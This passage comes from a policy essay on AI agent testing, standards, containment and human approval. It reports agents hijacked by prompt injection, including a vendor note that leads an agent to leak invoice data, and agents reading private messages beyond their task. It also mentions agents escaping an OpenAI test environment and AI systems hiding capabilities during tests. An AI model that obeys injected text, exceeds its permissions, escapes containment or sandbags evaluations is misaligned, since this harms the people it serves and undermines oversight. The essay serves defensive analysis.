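| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 and TS 4213 | Published in 2020 and 2022 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Work in several parts | Red teaming is relevant to them |
| Network's third joint exercise | Complete | Yes |

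### Whether to standardise now

UK AISI argues for early agreement on evaluation practices in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), because agreed practices should make evaluations easier to compare and so strengthen the science. NIST adds that sound evaluation practices can inform decisions about what to buy. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations commended NIST for a framework to improve validity and reproducibility in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

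Without common methods, a supplier can advertise whichever test makes its agent look best. A small buyer lacks the money to run its own test and the expertise to see what the supplier left out. The 2024 trial also supports the case for common methods, since even three expert institutes had to compare code before their maths scores agreed.

A standard could lock in a weak measure. NAAIMES warns that automating scoring creates pressure to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what the evaluator wants to know. It also warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material. A standard with a pass mark would make both problems worse, because developers who failed could lose sales.

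CAISI's hijacking study shows how a standardized test could fail. If a committee had adopted AgentDojo's existing attacks in late 2024 and required an agent to resist 85% of them, the agent CAISI tested would have passed, even though the strongest new attack hijacked it 81% of the time. The certified results would have been comparable and repeatable, but they would have badly misled buyers.

The two sides overlap, since the network's members are writing common guidance while also warning about its possible effects. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network agreed on clear objectives, transparent methods and statements of uncertainty, but that there is no scientific consensus yet on how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models. Standards bodies can therefore define terms and require full records now, but a pass mark for resistance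 to hijacking would be premature.

### Reporting first, and shorter reviews

One compromise is to standardise how tests are reported before standardising the tests themselves. NIST is trying something like this with its "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with the public and then hands to a standards body. The first two topics are testing and documentation. Documentation was the first to reach a full draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), and that draft is open for comment until 16 September. NIST has published a detailed outline for the testing draft.

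The network also favours report templates, but its members and the industry representatives they met could not agree on how flexible a template should be. A template for hijacking tests should at least require the exact model and harness, the agent's permissions, who wrote the attacks and when, how many attempts they made, and the results for each scenario. A supplier could complete the template after running a weak test, but these details would help buyers notice problems, such as attacks that were all two years old, and ask for better attacks.

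Publishing the attacks used in an evaluation helps criminals, as well as developers who want to train for the test. UK AISI summarises a proposal from the Canadian institute to be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and details of attacks. An independent laboratory could then inspect the withheld material for the buyer.

Another option is to review standards more often. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, which is too long for a list of attacks on agents. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022. But with frequent changes, suppliers would have to pay for new tests, and scores from different years might not be comparable. Laboratories could run the same agent through the old and new editions of a test to show how much harder it had become.

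A standards body could also fix the threat model, the records and the scoring rule for several years, and leave the attacks, which go out of date faster, to a laboratory. The laboratory would keep the attacks private, replace them every few months and give red-teamers a set number of hours to write new ones for each agent. NIST's AITE already keeps its test data private, so it could be a suitable host if NIST extended it from image analysis to attacks on agents.

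## Does immature testing justify restricting agents?

In the last sentence of the May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until testing and standards mature. They do not spell out how weak tests lead to a rule that agents should do only low-risk work, but the argument seems to need four premises:

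1. No available test can put a ceiling on how often an agent will misbehave in use.
2. Narrow access and reversible actions put a ceiling on the harm anyway.
3. Engineers can check those limits by established means.
4. The benefits an organisation gives up are worth less than the harm it avoids.

An organisation that cannot know how often its agent will fail can still limit the harm from each failure. If the premises hold, it should confine the agent to tasks where a failure would do little harm.

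### Can a test put a ceiling on misbehaviour?

Some recent results seem to have reached the best score the test allows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of its coding agent in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%.

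But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once raises the ceiling to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and CAISI's hijacking study found that attacks written for the target model can do far better than those written for another. The ceiling does not cover attacks outside the 72 scenarios.

The premise is too broad, because tests can measure how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes. The building firm can estimate how often its assistant gives a wrong delivery date by checking a few hundred replies. The agencies need only the narrower claim that no test puts an upper limit on how often future attacks will succeed. That claim covers any agent that reads mail from strangers.

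Restricting agents is consistent with how firms treat new bookkeepers. A sceptic might point out that firms let bookkeepers make payments even though no test bounds how often a new one will steal, but firms also contain that risk by requiring a second signature above a certain amount. The risk from an assistant can also spread further, because one email might hijack every copy of it, whereas one dishonest bookkeeper doesn't corrupt a thousand others.

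### Harm within the permitted access

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and propose sending it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check of the action or the recipient would pass. Detecting the violation requires knowing where the file's contents came from.

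The agencies can answer that they promise only to limit harm. The limit is easy to calculate for financial losses. If a payments agent can make ten payments a day of up to £480 each, and someone reconciles the account every five working days, the firm can lose at most £24,000 between checks.

Information has no such figure, because a leaked file may be worthless or may ruin the firm, and the leak can't be undone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks each file's origin and can block suspicious transfers. It reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Despite this large improvement, the firm would again be relying on a rate measured in a test.

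Least privilege therefore limits the harm only if what the agent can still reach has little value, which is a good reason for the agencies to restrict tasks as well as access.

### Containment also needs agent testing

The agencies' advice to check regularly whether an agent can bypass its safeguards seems to undermine their argument. If an operator has to test the agent before trusting the sandbox, weaknesses in agent tests also make the sandbox harder to trust. An agent that recognises the test might not try to escape, and the agencies warn that some AI systems hide their capabilities. The agents that got online from OpenAI's test environment also show that a limit can fail without anybody noticing.

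Established testing methods can show that a limit works as designed. For example, if the assistant's account has no permission to delete mail, the server will refuse a deletion whatever the model writes. These methods cannot show that there is no way around the limit, but that was already true when the only attackers were people. An operator can reduce the number of ways around it by removing tools and connections.

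The building firm's assistant cannot run code, so it has few ways to attack its sandbox. A coding agent has many more because it writes and runs its own programs. The premise is therefore sound for simple agents but doubtful for the most capable ones, where operators would most like to rely on it.

Tests of containment are easier to score than tests of a model's intentions, because the tester only has to check whether data left the sandbox. One escape proves that the limit is inadequate, but a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is adequate.

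### What the restriction costs

The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations with much to lose have evidently decided that the benefits justify the risk. Their decision is weak evidence that they were right, because they had no better tests than anyone else. But the agencies do not estimate the benefits, so they have not shown that the restriction does more good than harm.

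Restricting agents can reduce productivity and create extra work. Anthropic reports that customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

A simple calculation shows when the agencies' judgement is likely to be right. If an agent saves an amount *b* on each task and a failure costs *L*, it is worth using only if its failure rate is below *b*/*L*. The figures here are illustrative:

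| Task | Saving per task | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a delivery | £2 | £50 | 4% | About 75 |
| Pay an invoice, with no cap | £2 | £20,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The last column uses the same 95% standard and assumes independent trials. The firm could check 75 replies in a week or two, but it could not realistically check 30,000 payments. Even if it did, it would learn nothing about an attack nobody had tried yet.

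On these figures, immature testing justifies keeping the agent away from uncapped payments but not from routine mail. The conclusion changes when the saving is large, as it may be in cyber defence. It also depends on whether the firm counts other people's losses as well as its own.

### Can human approval replace a test?

If the manager checked every payment, the firm might not need to know how often the agent gets one wrong. That works only if the manager catches the errors, and in several experiments people missed many errors.

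Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing manual review with its own classifier. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. These facts may explain the low overall rate better than they explain the decline.

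*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel, in which 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 participants allowed. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages.

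Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

Better approval prompts help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24.2%. Their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the information rather than its presentation.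 The remaining difference could be due to chance.

Outside experiments, many users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

Suppose a payments agent proposes one fraudulent payment in every 1,000. A reviewer who misses 24% of them, as in the best condition of Hossain's study, would let through about one fraudulent payment in every 4,100 proposed payments. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about one in 1,160. Both rates are well above the one in 10,000 required for uncapped payments. Approval reduces the failure rate, but the firm can't know what rate remains until it knows how often the agent proposes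 a fraudulent payment and has tested how often reviewers miss one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms test reviewers by giving them requests that contain serious errors, and block those requests before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

Approval is most useful when requests are rare and the reviewer has time to consider each one. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of permission requests, though people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to send only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The agencies' advice to require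 approval for high-impact actions fits this evidence well, as long as the operator doesn't also require it for everything else.

A model can also act as the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the testers did. But an attacker may fool the classifier too, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

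### Graduated autonomy

The agencies' phased approach, which they call "graduated autonomy", relies on continuous evaluation but sets no thresholds. If evaluations are as weak as the agencies believe, it is not obvious what result could justify giving an agent more autonomy.

The answer depends on which danger the step increases. A record of supervised work is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but almost none about attacks, because the agent may not have been attacked yet. For a step that gives attackers more to gain, the operator should assume that the agent has already been hijacked and check that the limits still hold.

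The building firm could proceed like this:

| New permission | Result that would justify it | Limit if the result proves misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to known suppliers | About 75 varied drafts in a row that needed no correction | No attachments and no new addresses |
| Reply to strangers | A script posing as a hijacked assistant cannot get bank details past the proxy | A daily cap on messages |
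| Prepare payments for approval | The manager catches false invoices planted as a test | Only accounts already on file |
| Pay small invoices alone | About 720 prepared payments in a row that needed no correction | £480 per payment and a weekly total the firm can afford to lose |

The last row shows how containment can compensate for weak tests. With no cap, the firm would need about 30,000 clean payments to show that the failure rate is acceptable. A cap of £480 reduces the loss from a single failure enough to make a rate of about 0.4% acceptable, and 720 clean payments are enough to show that. This covers only ordinary mistakes, so the weekly total has to limit the loss from an attack.

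Firms can also raise an agent's autonomy without meaning to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is operating at a higher level of autonomy than the firm's policy says. A long run of approvals is not a good reason to stop asking for them, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. The firm should count only the drafts that someone checked properly, and restart the count when the supplier changes the model.

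### Do organisations follow the advice?

The available surveys suggest that many do not, although none directly measures compliance with the May guidance. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA. While 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. In 65% of the organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29% of those cases had a measurable effect on the business. A security vendor sponsored the survey, but that does not easily explain why so many respondents contradicted themselves.

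Two other surveys found similar problems. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). An EY survey found that companies' governance plans lagged behind the technology they were using (Geller, 2026, *Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools*).

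Usage records are more reliable than surveys. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. These users are mostly software developers, who may be more confident than a typical office worker, and some may have been working in a sandbox.

It is too early to say whether the guidance has had any effect. Measuring that would require asking the same organisations the same questions before and after May 2026. The evidence shows that publishing advice has not been enough to make least privilege normal practice.

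### The case for faster adoption

The best argument against the agencies' caution rests partly on their own plans to use agents. GCHQ, the parent body of the UK's NCSC, plans a national defence system called Cyber Shield. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, wants it working within five years, with agents that respond to threats in energy, water, healthcare and other sectors. According to The Record, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend systems in real time, under the control of the organisations that own them.

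In April, Dan Jarvis, the UK's Security Minister, argued for speed, saying, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy" (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new tools, so an adequate defence will come to require access to those tools. In December, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported similar pressure in the United States.

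On this view, restricting agents can weaken security as well as reduce efficiency. Suppose an agent can disconnect a suspicious laptop at three in the morning. A false alarm wastes half a day of an employee's work, worth say £150, and a missed attack costs £50,000. If only one alert in 100 is real, then for every 100 alerts the agent would cause £14,850 of disruption and prevent £50,000 of damage, so it would be worth using even though it was wrong 99% of the time.

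Restricting agents until tests improve may also delay the evidence from real use that would improve those tests. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* says that evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real use. Government specialists have instead used advanced AI to scan the government's own public code for vulnerabilities, working together in person in weekly sessions.

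These arguments refute the case for banning agents from critical sectors, but they are weaker against a rule that restricts individual actions. Scanning code changes nothing, and staff can reconnect a laptop that an agent has disconnected. An operator could allow both actions under the agencies' method of classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, with an hourly cap on how many machines the agent may disconnect. The same reasoning does not justify letting an agent rewrite a hospital's firewall.

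The plans for Cyber Shield also depend on better assurance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists Cyber Shield's requirements, which include reliable, explainable AI that organisations can use confidently in production. The Record reports that fully autonomous vulnerability repair does not exist yet, and that the NCSC says some functions need significant progress.

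Many defenders are cautious for the same reason. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams were using agents for defence, 20% were running pilots and 20% had no plans to try them. One respondent said that a "confidently wrong" agent is worse than a slow one.

### The case for binding limits

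Voluntary advice works best when those who ignore it suffer the consequences. But an operator that gives an agent too much access may instead harm a supplier, a customer or a stranger, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. The operator has little reason to include those parties' losses in *L* when it decides whether an agent is worth using. The surveys suggest that many organisations do not even take precautions that would protect themselves.

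A legal rule confining agents to low-risk tasks would be hard to enforce, because inspectors could disagree about which tasks are low-risk. It could also prohibit useful defensive work. Requirements for containment would be easier to check. A law could require a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire, logs the agent cannot alter and a working off switch, and it could require operators to notify anyone their agents harm. Legislators could adopt these requirements before agent evaluations mature, because none of them depends on predicting how a model will behave.

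Such rules would burden small firms, so they should fall mainly on the companies that supply agents. The building firm, for example, depends on its software company to redesign its assistant's credentials. Precise rules may also go out of date, especially if they name a particular technology. Governments could try them on their own systems first, for example through CISA's binding directives to US federal civilian agencies.
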